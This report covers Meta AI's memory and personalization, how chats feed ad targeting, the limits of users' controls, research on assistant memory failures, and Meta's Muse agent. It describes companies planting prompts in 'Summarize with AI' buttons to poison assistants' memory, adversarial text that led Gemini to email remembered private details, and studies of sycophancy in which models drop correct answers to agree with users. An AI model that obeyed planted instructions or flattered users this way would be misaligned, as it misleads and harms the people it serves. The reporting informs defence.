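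Meta's policy allows less data to be used for developing AI than for personalization. The list for developing AI covers public content, interactions with Meta's AI features (including private chats with Meta AI), and information from partners, vendors and other third parties. It doesn't include viewing history or people's private messages to each other.

News coverage disagreed about whether data from outside businesses could also be used for training. eWEEK noted that the June announcement didn't mention this use. Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* concluded that Meta could and would train on the data, because the company uses it to improve its services.

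The policy partly supports Android Authority because it allows Meta to develop AI with information from third parties. 日本時事新聞 also reported that Meta told the Japanese working group it trains on such information. But this information could be anything from a licensed collection of photographs to a record of someone's shopping. Meta has reserved the right to train on a record of a tent purchase, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

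If Meta's AI can't answer a question, Meta also shares the user's messages and general information, such as their region, with selected outside partners. In 2023, it gave search providers as an example. Naidu found that the December 2025 policy dropped an earlier written assurance that Meta wouldn't give third parties identifying details such as a username, unless the message itself contained them. The removal doesn't mean that Meta has begun sharing usernames.

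### What Meta gains

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), $63.06 billion of that, or about 97.6%, came from advertising.

Chats are valuable to an advertising company because they can show what someone is about to do. Suppose a shop earns $40 on each pair of hiking boots. If 2 in every 1,000 people who see its ad buy a pair, each showing of the ad is worth 8 cents to the shop. If Meta can find people who are planning a hike, and 5 in 1,000 of them buy, each showing is worth 20 cents, so Meta can charge the shop more. These figures are invented, but a 1% rise in Meta's actual advertising revenue would come to about $630 million a quarter.

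It isn't known how much chats already contribute to Meta's ad growth. The average price of an ad on Meta's apps rose 14% over the year to the third quarter, and the number of ads shown rose 10%. Meta partly credited its AI systems but didn't say how much they contributed, EconoTimes noted. Those systems use many other signals, and they were improving before chats were added. In July 2025, Meta reported that a new model for choosing ads had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, according to PPC Land.

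Meta also benefits from better answers, because people who find the assistant useful will return to it and reveal more about what they want. The user and the advertising business therefore want the same thing from a conversation much of the time, but it is harder to say what Meta will do when their interests conflict.

### Bender's objection and Meta's reply

Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-authored a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, thinks the arrangement gives Meta a reason to get people to reveal more about themselves. The day after Meta announced the change, she told Roytburg (2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*) that the obvious next worry was whether the chatbot would nudge people into disclosing things that make them easier to target.

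She believes people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly, under an "illusion of privacy", when they are handing the information to a company. She also argues that if conversations help to sell ads, Meta earns more when people keep talking, whether or not a longer conversation does them any good.

Meta called the change a "natural progression" of its personalization. Christy Harris, who manages privacy and data policy at the company, told reporters that people already assumed their chats affected their ads and that Meta wanted to be open about the change before it began. She gave the example of someone who asks about a family vacation and then sees family travel reels and hotel ads. Meta told Roytburg that it was focused on building a good product and that ads would not appear inside the chats.

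Meta is right that the basic method is familiar. It has long inferred people's interests from what they do and chosen ads to match, and the hiking example works the same way. Some people surely assumed that it used their chats too. But Harris gave no figures in the reported remarks, and people who expected the practice may still be unhappy about it.

Of Meta, Google, TikTok and LY Corporation, only Meta reported using chats with its assistant to target ads elsewhere. 日本時事新聞 reported that Google told the Japanese working group it doesn't use Gemini conversations for targeted ads, and TikTok said it doesn't personalize ads with the content of AI conversations. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan, shows ads that match a user's current question and was considering using past conversations.

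Two surveys cited by PPC Land offer limited evidence of how people view the use of AI chats for ads, because neither asked about it. In one for the privacy group noyb, 7% of Meta users wanted the company to train AI on their personal data and 66% were opposed. In a study by Deloitte and Meta, 78% of US consumers wanted personalization that saves them money. Each result suits the organization behind it, though the same person could easily agree with both majorities.

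The revenue figures show that the incentive behind Bender's prediction is real. That makes her concern reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Meta AI presses people for personal details. Such behavior would also be hard to recognize from a single conversation. If a parent asks for weekend ideas and the assistant asks how old the children are, the answer improves the suggestion and also makes the parent's advertising profile more valuable.

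Comparing many conversations would be more informative. Meta initially left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the change, so researchers could compare how often the assistant asked personal questions there and in the United States, before and after December 2025. An increase only where Meta used chats for ads would support Bender's claim, especially if the extra questions did little to improve the answers. Meta has the conversation records to do this. Outsiders could try a smaller version by giving the assistant the same requests in different countries, but they would have needed to start before the change to get the full comparison.

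## What can a user see, delete or switch off?

When Meta announced memory and personalization in January 2025, users could delete what the assistant remembered but couldn't turn either feature off. Meta mentioned only deletion in its announcement. When The Verge asked whether people could disable personalization, Meta spokesperson Emil Vazquez said the company didn't "offer an opt-out for these features at this time" and believed "the best experiences are personalized". Meta gave TechCrunch the same answer about personalization, according to Maginative's *Meta AI Rolls Out New Memory and Personalization Features*.

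### Has Meta added an opt-out since?

Meta added two partial opt-outs in 2026, but neither one turns off the features it announced in January 2025.

In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, these conversations run in a secure environment that even Meta can't see into, and they disappear by default. Users can keep a particular conversation private this way, but only if they choose Incognito Chat before they start it.

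In July 2026 Meta AI began using purchases and other activity that outside companies report to Meta in its answers. Users can stop this by turning off a setting named "Activity from other businesses", which Meta extended to cover AI answers that same month. With the setting off, the assistant still draws on the user's profile, their Facebook and Instagram activity and its memories, much as it did in 2025.

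Meta AI users also have no setting that stops their chats from affecting their feeds and ads. Vazquez confirmed this for ads in October 2025, saying "there isn't an opt out for this feature", according to Ars Technica's *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads*. This was still the case in August 2026, according to Engadget's *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads*.

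Meta explains on its help pages how to save, view and delete details in Meta AI's memory, but doesn't mention a switch that stops the assistant from saving them. Some versions of the app may have one. ChatGPT has such a switch, but OpenAI warns that turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on.

Meta AI's users therefore have to rely on a set of narrower controls.

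| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved memory | Use of that saved detail | The chat it came from remains, and the assistant may still mention the detail if the user discussed it recently |
| Delete all chats and media | The chats no longer appear in the user's history | Public posts stay up, and activity still personalizes answers |
| Type /reset-ai or /reset-all-ais | The AI loses its copy of the conversation and the details it saved | The visible chat usually remains, as do ad personalization and training |
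| Move an account out of Accounts Center | Within 7 days, Meta stops combining its data with other accounts' data for personalization | Data that Meta has already combined stays combined |
| Change ad preferences | Some ads, by topic, category or advertiser | Meta still uses chats to personalize posts and other ads |
| Turn off "Activity from other businesses" | Use of outside data to personalize ads, feeds and AI answers | Businesses still send the data, and Meta may use it to improve its products |
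| Use Incognito Chat | Meta can't see that conversation, by its own account | Ordinary chats and activity are unaffected |

*Main controls that affect Meta AI, late 2026. Menus and availability vary by app and country.*

### Saved memories

In the Meta AI app, users can see what the assistant has saved by tapping their profile picture and then Memory. They can swipe left to delete one detail, or tap Manage to select several. Meta says they can also type a request such as "Forget that I'm a vegan". Users may want to check the list after a typed request, because a chatbot can reply that it has forgotten something when the record is still saved.

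The list may include details from other apps. Meta says that if someone links their accounts in Accounts Center, Meta AI remembers what they tell it across all of them. These controls don't apply to Meta's agent Muse, which keeps its own memory.

Deleting every saved memory doesn't erase everything Meta AI knows about a user. The parent in Meta's family weekend example could delete the memory that they have a partner and two young children, and the assistant could still use their home location and the country music reels. The parent could remove the location from their Facebook profile and turn off location access on their phone, but Engadget notes that Meta may still estimate where someone is from their internet address and other signals. The reels are harder to exclude because Meta has no single setting that stops it from learning from what people watch, like and follow.

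### Chats

Deleting a memory leaves the original chat in place. To remove all chats from the Meta AI app, users open Settings, then "Data & privacy", then "Manage your information", and choose "Delete all chats and media". Meta says the chats and prompts will then no longer appear in the user's history. Public videos that the user made with AI stay up, and so do other people's videos that include them. The instructions don't cover saved memories, so users who want those gone too may need to delete them separately.

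On that page, Meta describes what the user can see after a deletion but doesn't specify when it erases its own copy. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Meta decides case by case how long it needs information, based on factors that include how a feature works and Meta's legal obligations.

In AI chats on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, people can type /reset-ai. AARP, an American organization for older people, says this deletes the AI's copy of the chat and its context. The command /reset-all-ais does the same for every AI chat in the app. Both commands leave the user's copy on the screen. But in chats with a business that uses Meta's AI, Meta says /reset-ai deletes the conversation for the user, Meta and the business.

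Users can also export their Meta AI data before deleting anything. Meta may take up to 30 days to email a link, and the user then has four days to download the file. According to Meta, the file leaves out anything the user has deleted from their account, so an export made after deletion is poor evidence that Meta has erased every copy.

### Linked accounts

Meta (2026) announced in April that it would turn each Accounts Center into a "Meta Account" over the following year, so users may see either name. A Meta Account includes WhatsApp only if the user has added it. Users can also keep separate Meta Accounts, for instance one for Facebook and another for Instagram.

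A user can separate accounts from inside the Meta AI app by opening Accounts Center in the settings, choosing "Manage accounts" and moving one out, according to Meta's *How to add or remove an account from Accounts Center*. This may disable shared logins and other connected features.

Meta's *How we use your information across your profiles* promises that when a user separates linked accounts, the company will stop combining their information for personalization within seven days, but "Your previously combined info would remain combined." Someone who linked WhatsApp to Instagram in 2025 and separates them now can limit how Meta uses future chats, but can't undo what it has already combined. Meta also continues to use information across accounts for safety, to count its users and to check that its products work.

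Linking accounts can occasionally help a user who wants less personalization. If the user has turned off "Activity from other businesses" on one account, Meta applies that choice to every account in the same Accounts Center, according to Meta's *Settings you can manage across your accounts in an Accounts Center*. The choice still applies to an account that the user later removes from the Accounts Center.

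### Ad preferences

When Meta announced in October 2025 that chats would affect feeds and ads, it told users "You're in Control" and pointed them to Ads Preferences and its feed controls. With these, users can ask to see fewer ads about topics such as alcohol, gambling, parenting or pets, remove themselves from categories that Meta associates with them, and choose which profile details it uses for ads. They can also see which advertisers have included them in an audience and stop Meta from using those audiences to show them ads.

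These tools change what someone sees after Meta has drawn conclusions about them. A person who chats about a pregnancy and then asks for fewer parenting ads should see fewer of them, but Meta can still use the chat to recommend posts. The ad settings don't control the assistant's answers either.

### How the setting for outside data changed in 2026

Until July 2026, people had two settings for data from other companies. Meta withdrew "Your activity off Meta technologies", which let people disconnect the data from their account. It renamed the other, an ad setting called "Activity information from ad partners", to "Activity from other businesses" and extended it to feeds and AI answers.

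Facebook, as Meta was then named, introduced the withdrawn setting in 2019 as "Off-Facebook Activity". The company promised that if people cleared their activity, it would remove identifying information from the data, and added, "We won’t know which websites you visited or what you did there". It expected the tool to have some effect on its business but considered people's control over their data more important. tbreak's *Meta Replaces Off-Facebook Activity With Weaker Control* quotes this promise as evidence that Meta's priorities have since changed.

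| | Your activity off Meta technologies | Activity from other businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Do businesses keep sending data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can Meta keep a copy? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user disconnect the data from their account? | Yes | No |
| Which uses does it cover? | Targeted ads, and in principle any use that depends on knowing whose data it is | Ads, feeds and AI answers |
| Does it have side effects? | Disconnecting future activity disabled Facebook Login | Meta lists none |

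*The withdrawn setting and the one Meta kept.*

Meta argued that the two settings "cover similar ground" and that one would be simpler. The argument has some merit, since someone could easily have changed one setting without realizing that the other existed, whereas a single switch now covers ads, feeds and the assistant. The old tool also stopped people who disconnected their future activity from using their Facebook account to sign in to other services, according to Consumer Reports.

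Critics think Meta has removed the stronger of the two protections. The digital rights group EFF had recommended the old setting in its privacy guide. tbreak noted that under the new setting, businesses may still send Meta a person's activity whichever option that person chooses, and Meta may anonymize it or use it to improve its products. When PCMag asked Vazquez whether this reading was right, he did not dispute it and referred the magazine to the June announcement.

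tbreak goes too far in one respect, because it describes the old tool as stopping Meta from retaining the data. Consumer Reports found that Meta kept a copy after disconnecting it and used it in analytics reports for websites and advertisers. What people have lost is the ability to break the link between the data and their account.

That link matters because Meta can change how it uses the data, as it did in July 2026. Purchase reports that no longer identified the buyer would have been little use for personalizing AI answers. The critics have the better argument, since Meta could have put both choices on one page and kept the option to disconnect.

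The remaining setting is still worth turning off for anyone who doesn't want the assistant to use their shopping history. It is in Accounts Center, under "Your information and permissions". A reporter who looked there in June 2026 for WAKA's *What The Tech* found activity from nearly 100 companies, including almost 400 interactions from the streaming service Peacock.

Turning the setting off doesn't block every ad based on outside data, because advertisers can still upload customer lists, as Engadget points out. A user can also create an exception by accident if they connect a shop's account to Facebook or Instagram for easier checkout. Meta may then use that shop's data even with the setting off, according to Meta's *Shop with external businesses by connecting your accounts to Facebook or Instagram*.

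### Forgetting a health detail

Suppose a user in the United States tells the Meta AI app in March that they have type 2 diabetes and asks for breakfast ideas. In June they decide they don't want the assistant to have this information.

A user who wants to remove a diagnosis from Meta AI's saved memory can look for it in the Memory list and delete it if it's there. It may not be, since Meta says it tries to keep sensitive topics out. They would also need to check for related entries, such as "The user prefers low-sugar breakfasts", which the assistant may have saved separately. Meta doesn't say that deleting one detail removes others that suggest the same thing.

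The original March chat still contains the diagnosis, and the assistant may still draw on it if the chat counts as "recent", a term Meta doesn't define. Deleting the chat as well should remove this source, at least from the user's side, but it is unclear how long Meta keeps its own copy.

By June, Meta has had three months to infer interests from the conversation. Its promise to keep health topics out of ads doesn't cover the feed, which might now include more videos about managing blood sugar. If the user watched any of them, that created new activity data that doesn't depend on the chat.

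Meta's deletion instructions give no way to remove inferred interests, which can still affect the assistant's answers. After deleting both the memory and the chat, the user could ask for breakfast ideas in July and get low-sugar recipes again. They couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the deletion had failed or the assistant was relying on the videos. Buying a blood glucose monitor from an online pharmacy could have the same effect if the pharmacy reports purchases to Meta and the user has left "Activity from other businesses" on.

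Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company trained a model on this chat. If it did, deleting the chat in June wouldn't change a model Meta had already trained. The model probably wouldn't repeat a remark from one person's conversation, but Meta couldn't find and delete the remark either, because the model doesn't store it as a separate record.

Meta could still leave a deleted chat out of future training. For voice conversations with Meta AI on its Quest headsets, it promises that deleted recordings and transcripts "will no longer be used to improve Meta products". Its instructions for deleting chats in the Meta AI app contain no equivalent promise. In September, *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) explained that owners of Meta's glasses can stop the company from training on their photos and videos.

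Users in the EU and UK can use Meta's Privacy Center to object to training. An accepted objection covers only the future development of Meta's models, according to the Irish online safety site Webwise. For users in the United States, AARP points to an objection form in Facebook's Help Center but cautions that Facebook doesn't guarantee it will agree to an objection. The form's title refers to information from third parties, so it may not cover chats with the assistant.

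Users have more control over what they ask in Incognito Chat, which Meta presents as suitable for questions about health. If it works as described, Meta never has a readable copy of the conversation to use for ads, feeds or training. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) cautioned in August that questions remained about how to verify this.

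## Does memory make the answers better, and what does it get wrong?

Meta has published no figures on whether memory or personalization improves Meta AI's answers. The closest it has come is a remark by its chief financial officer, Susan Li, in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that in early testing "personalized responses drive higher levels of engagement". Li gave no numbers and did not mention the quality of the answers. People may also engage more because the first answer missed the point and they had to ask again.

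Meta introduced Active Memory with Muse Wonder in October 2026 and brought it to both its agent Muse and Meta AI on 6 November, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本*. Meta reported that the upgraded models in Muse forgot information they needed for a goal 2.4 times less often, equivalent to 5 failures instead of 12. 杨 does not give the starting rate or an equivalent figure for Meta AI.

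Meta also has its own memory test, MemoryBench. Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on it, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 81.4, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026). The AI-run site noted that Meta's description of the test doesn't give the number of questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of the gap between two such scores would be about 3.7 points, so a lead of 4.1 could easily be luck, but with 2,000 it would be about 1.2 points, and the lead would be hard to dismiss.

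Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from other assistants, and how far it applies to Meta AI depends on what caused each result. If a language model misjudges which personal details belong in an email, Meta's models could well do the same. A fault in how another company's software saves or deletes records, however, is weak evidence about Meta AI.

### Recalling and updating facts

Current models handle simple recall well. The Stochastic Parrot ran a 24-question recall test on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four got every question right, so the test was evidently too easy to rank them. The MemoryBench scores suggest that even the best models still make errors on harder memory tasks.

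A wrong answer about a user can come from an error in recording, updating or using a fact, according to 机器之心's *给AI装上记忆，它就真的记对了吗？* (2026), an article about the benchmark HaluMem. The user sees the same mistake in every case, so a company can't tell which part of its system to fix from a test that grades only final answers.

Remembered preferences seem to be harder to update when the user only implies the change. Suppose the vegan user from Meta's breakfast example mentions that a doctor has put them on a diet with salmon twice a week. A person would conclude that the user now eats fish, but an assistant might go on suggesting lentils. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said* (2026) describes a study that tested nine models on this problem, using 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when users said that a preference had changed. When an event only implied the change,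 the models were right in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people.

Those figures may be unreliable because they come from the Barlark article, which a language model wrote, and not from the study itself. The article also reports that accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. Much of the failure may therefore come from the test's setup, which differs from people's ordinary conversations with Meta AI.

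Assistants can also save things the user never meant to tell them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users with 83 kinds of personal details and held about 3,800 conversations. In some of these, the user pasted in text that contained personal details and happened to include a word such as "remember", as a forwarded email might, then asked for help with an unrelated task.

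The share of details stored was about 25 percentage points higher in Copilot, 16 in Claude and 11 in Gemini when conversations contained such words. Meta AI also responds to "Remember" as a request to save something, so a pasted email containing the word could plausibly make it store more details too, unless Meta's software can distinguish the user's own words from copied text.

Some companies have tried to exploit assistants' memory. Microsoft security researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The prompts told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A person who asked for a summary could end up with a false preference in the assistant's memory and get biased recommendations for months.

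### Following stated preferences

People who ask an assistant to remember a preference usually want it to apply that preference without being reminded, but applying it everywhere can be a mistake. Someone who likes jokes and emoji in everyday messages probably doesn't want them in a letter disputing a tax bill.

*BenchPreS* has models write to other people on a user's behalf. Its Appropriate Application Rate measures how often the model uses a preference when it fits, and its Misapplication Rate measures how often the model uses one when it should have left it out. As an invented example, suppose a user likes jokes, and an assistant adds them to 18 of 20 messages to friends and 12 of 20 letters to officials. It would score 90% on the first measure, a strong result, and 60% on the second, a poor one because lower is better.

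The benchmark's main finding is that models that follow preferences more strongly also misapply them more often. Even the best models had trouble adjusting to the setting. A company that measures only whether its assistant follows saved preferences could therefore make the assistant worse while improving its score.

This probably matters less for many of the things people ask Meta AI. If the assistant remembers that a user likes spicy food and adds extra chilli to a recipe for one, the user gets what they wanted. The risk grows when the answer is for other people, such as a menu for an office party.

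### Bringing up details where they don't belong

Most research on this problem is based on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Both disclosures reveal the same fact, so classifying it as public or private can't explain why only one of them is wrong. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarizes the relevant factors as people's social roles, the purpose of the disclosure and the norms that govern it.

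An assistant with memory carries information from one setting into another by design. A user may mention a divorce while preparing to meet a lawyer and, a month later, ask for help with an email to a landlord. The assistant can still draw on the first conversation, so it has to determine that the divorce is irrelevant to the email.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models get this wrong. The team, at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, cited Meta AI's memory feature as one of the systems that prompted the work. They created 10 fictional people, each with about 147 personal details in areas such as health, finance and relationships, and asked models to write messages on their behalf, for instance to a bank's loan officer or an emergency room. Each person had about 46 such tasks, and the model received all of that person's details with every task.

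To score the messages, the researchers first had GPT-5 judge whether each detail belonged in the message from the standpoint of three kinds of people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept a judgment only if all three agreed. On average, a task had about 7 details that belonged in the message and 84 that should be left out. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then read each message and listed the details it revealed.

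The study reports two numbers for each model. Completeness is the average share of needed details that appear in a message. The violation rate is the share of details that the model reveals at least once where they don't belong, across five attempts at each task. Either number alone would be misleading, because a model could avoid every violation by writing nothing personal, or reach full completeness by including everything.

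| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

*Results from Mireshghallah and colleagues, rounded. A lower violation rate and a higher completeness are better.*

The 44% figure for Llama counts a detail as revealed if it slipped out in even one attempt, so it isn't the share of messages that contained a leak. If a detail has a probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the slips are independent, the probability that it appears in at least one of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 2% risk per message becomes almost 10% over five messages. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers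 ran each task five times.

This way of counting suits a lasting memory, since a landlord who learns about a tenant's divorce can't unlearn it. But it makes the assistants look worse than judging each message separately would.

The leaks included a message telling a landlord that the prospective tenant had temporarily lost their nursing license, and another giving an emergency room the amount of a withheld bonus. More often, a model chose the right subject but gave too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office about 82% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14% of the ones it should have left out.

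Instructions to protect privacy reduced violations but also made answers less complete, because the model mostly just wrote less. Reasoning before answering worked better, cutting violations with almost no loss of completeness in a comparison of two versions of a Qwen model. Adding more irrelevant details to memory raised GPT-5's violations without improving its messages, which is a good reason to save less.

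The scores are out of date, since every model in the table is more than a year old. Muse Spark, which has replaced Llama in Meta AI, can reason for longer before answering. Later work also shows that training makes a large difference. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a method for teaching models when to disclose a detail cut a small Qwen model's violation rate from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training can also do harm, because a model that has learned to be more helpful may start volunteering private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Muse Spark could therefore be much better than Llama or somewhat worse.

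Meta AI also differs from the test in ways that should reduce the risk. Meta says it tries to keep sensitive topics out of memory, whereas the fictional profiles were full of them. Most answers from Meta AI go only to the user, who already knows about the divorce, so a reminder may be unwelcome but discloses nothing until someone else sees it.

The danger increases when an assistant can send messages. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email, and 31.9% of their attempts led it to disclose a remembered detail to an outside recipient. They used adversarial text, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary emails, but it does show that an assistant can leak a detail the user didn't type into that conversation.

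### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. An assistant with information about its user has more to agree with, and two studies suggest that memory can make sycophancy considerably worse.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), 38 students at US colleges brought their usual questions to a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on that person's part.

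The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. GPT-4o graded the replies. On a sample of 300, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
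| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

*Results from Jain and colleagues.*

For three of the five models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile matters more than the facts about the user. Consistent with this, conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

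Llama 4 Scout is the closest of these models to Meta AI, but its result is hard to interpret. It produced nonsense with 38% of the chat histories, so the researchers had to exclude those. They also suggest that Llama may have been bad at building memory profiles, which would explain why its profiles had no clear effect. GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five, and its result shows that knowing more about a user doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

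The study also covered political explanations, with full chat histories as the context. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini reflected a student's views more closely only when they could infer those views from the chats. The match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when a model understood the student's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all. Some users would welcome this modest shift, but it could gradually narrow the range of arguments they encounter.

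In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions with a correct answer. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question, then asked models a question that the belief would lead them to answer wrongly. The model received either the whole earlier conversation or only what one of three commercial memory systems had saved from it. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

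| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

*Share of correct answers that changed to the user's wrong one, from Bensal and colleagues.*

The harm was small on factual questions, at about two extra errors per hundred. It was severe on moral questions, where all five models in the study at least tripled their error rate with one of the memory systems. The researchers mainly blame the step that extracts memories, because it often keeps the user's belief and discards the assistant's correction.

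Mem0 saves details only from the user's messages. This keeps the assistant's suggestions out of the record, but it would also discard the assistant's explanation of why a belief is false. When the assistant in the test pushed back against the user's mistake, Zep's error rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while Mem0's barely changed.

The test probably overstates how large the effect would be in everyday use. Each memory store held only one conversation, and Mem0 supplied between one and two memories per moral question, so the mistaken belief was almost the only information the model had about the user. In a real account, it would be one record among dozens, and a search might not return it.

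Bensal and colleagues also give some of the clearest evidence that memory can help. When the user's stored belief was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the model switched to the right answer in 38% to 43% of the science cases and 72% to 87% of the moral ones. Memory makes a model defer to its user, which is useful if the user is right. When the user admitted their mistake during the conversation, Mem0's error rate on moral questions dropped from 42.1% to 6.9%.

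Given these findings, Li's remark about engagement is less clearly good news. People tend to prefer replies that affirm them, so personalization could increase engagement partly by making the assistant too agreeable. Meta could check this by measuring how often Meta AI corrects users with memory on and with it off, and publishing the results.

### Journalists' tests of Meta AI

Most tests of Meta AI itself come from reporters. The best known is *Zuckerberg's new Meta AI app gets personal in a very creepy way*, by the Washington Post columnist Fowler (2025). When he first opened the app, he asked it to describe him in three emojis, and it could do so at once because it had years of information from Facebook and Instagram. He then deliberately raised sensitive subjects, and the app saved several of them, including fertility and payday loans, as his interests.

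When Fowler deleted the memories, the app warned him that the assistant could still use the original chat, so he had to find and delete that too, or use a setting that deleted everything. He found no way to stop the app from saving chats or memories, and the closest substitute was to use the Meta AI website without logging in. At the time, ChatGPT already had a temporary mode that kept a conversation out of the user's history. Meta launched Incognito Chat a year later, which partly addresses the problem.

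Meta spokesman Thomas Richards replied that the company provides "transparency and control throughout". Fowler could see the memories and eventually delete them, but Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the disclosures and privacy choices "laughably bad" and advised people to use the app only for superficial prompts.

Fowler's file showed that at least some sensitive topics got into memory despite Meta's efforts to keep them out. His test of one account doesn't show how often this happens to other people, or how many sensitive remarks the app correctly ignored. It also doesn't show whether Meta's filter failed or was never meant to cover some of these topics. Fertility is plainly a health topic, but Meta may never have classed payday loans or divorce as sensitive. Because Fowler was testing what the app stored, his results don't show whether the stored details made its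 answers better or worse.

In a larger study, Jarin and colleagues deleted everything their fictional users had told five assistants, then questioned the assistants again. Personal details still surfaced in all five, at average rates from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. Specific questions also brought out details missing from the visible memory lists. This gap averaged 21 percentage points in ordinary conversations, though it was zero for Claude. The study didn't include Meta AI, and each company's deletion software is different, so these rates can't be applied to Meta AI. But they give users of any assistant a reason to doubt that an empty memory list means everything has been deleted.

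Three months after Fowler's review, *Meta's Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (Bloomberg, 2025) made almost the opposite complaint, calling the app "under-personalized and inconsistent" and saying it lagged behind its rivals. Both reviews could easily have been right, because an assistant can save too much about its users and still make little use of it in its answers.

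## What does Meta's agent Muse record about users and the people they know?

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can send emails, fill in website forms, book travel and make purchases. Users can connect it to their email, calendar and other apps. Many of these tasks involve other people, and Muse keeps records about both them and the user. These records are far more detailed than the "certain details" that Meta AI saves from one-to-one chats.

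### An agent with its own computer

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People can use it through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. It is free for most purposes, and Meta sells subscriptions to people who want to do more.

Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a separate computer that software simulates in Meta's cloud. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which the blogger John Gruber noted that this machine is persistent. A file that Muse writes on Monday is therefore still there on Friday. The machine also holds the user's data and the logins for any connected services. According to Social Media Today, Muse can also draw on the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles.

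Muse can make suggestions without being asked. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe reel that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for the user's dinner party, and accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. This requires a record of each friend's dietary restrictions.

| | Meta AI | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Answers questions | Carries out tasks |
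| When it acts | When someone asks | Also on its own initiative |
| Main sources | Chats, account activity and reports from outside businesses | Chats, connected apps such as email, and Facebook and Instagram profiles |
| Records about other people | Facts that come up in chats | A page on each person in the user's life, under Meta's instructions |
| Does Meta use conversations for ads? | Yes, in most regions | No, according to Meta |

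*Main differences between the two products, late 2026.*

A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. These safeguards mostly control what leaves the machine, so Muse could presumably write a note about a friend and store it there without anyone's approval.

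*Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that people had downloaded the app more than 5 million times by 1 October. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data, reported that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week. Only about 3 million of them gave it a prompt. The others may have just read a suggestion or checked on a task.

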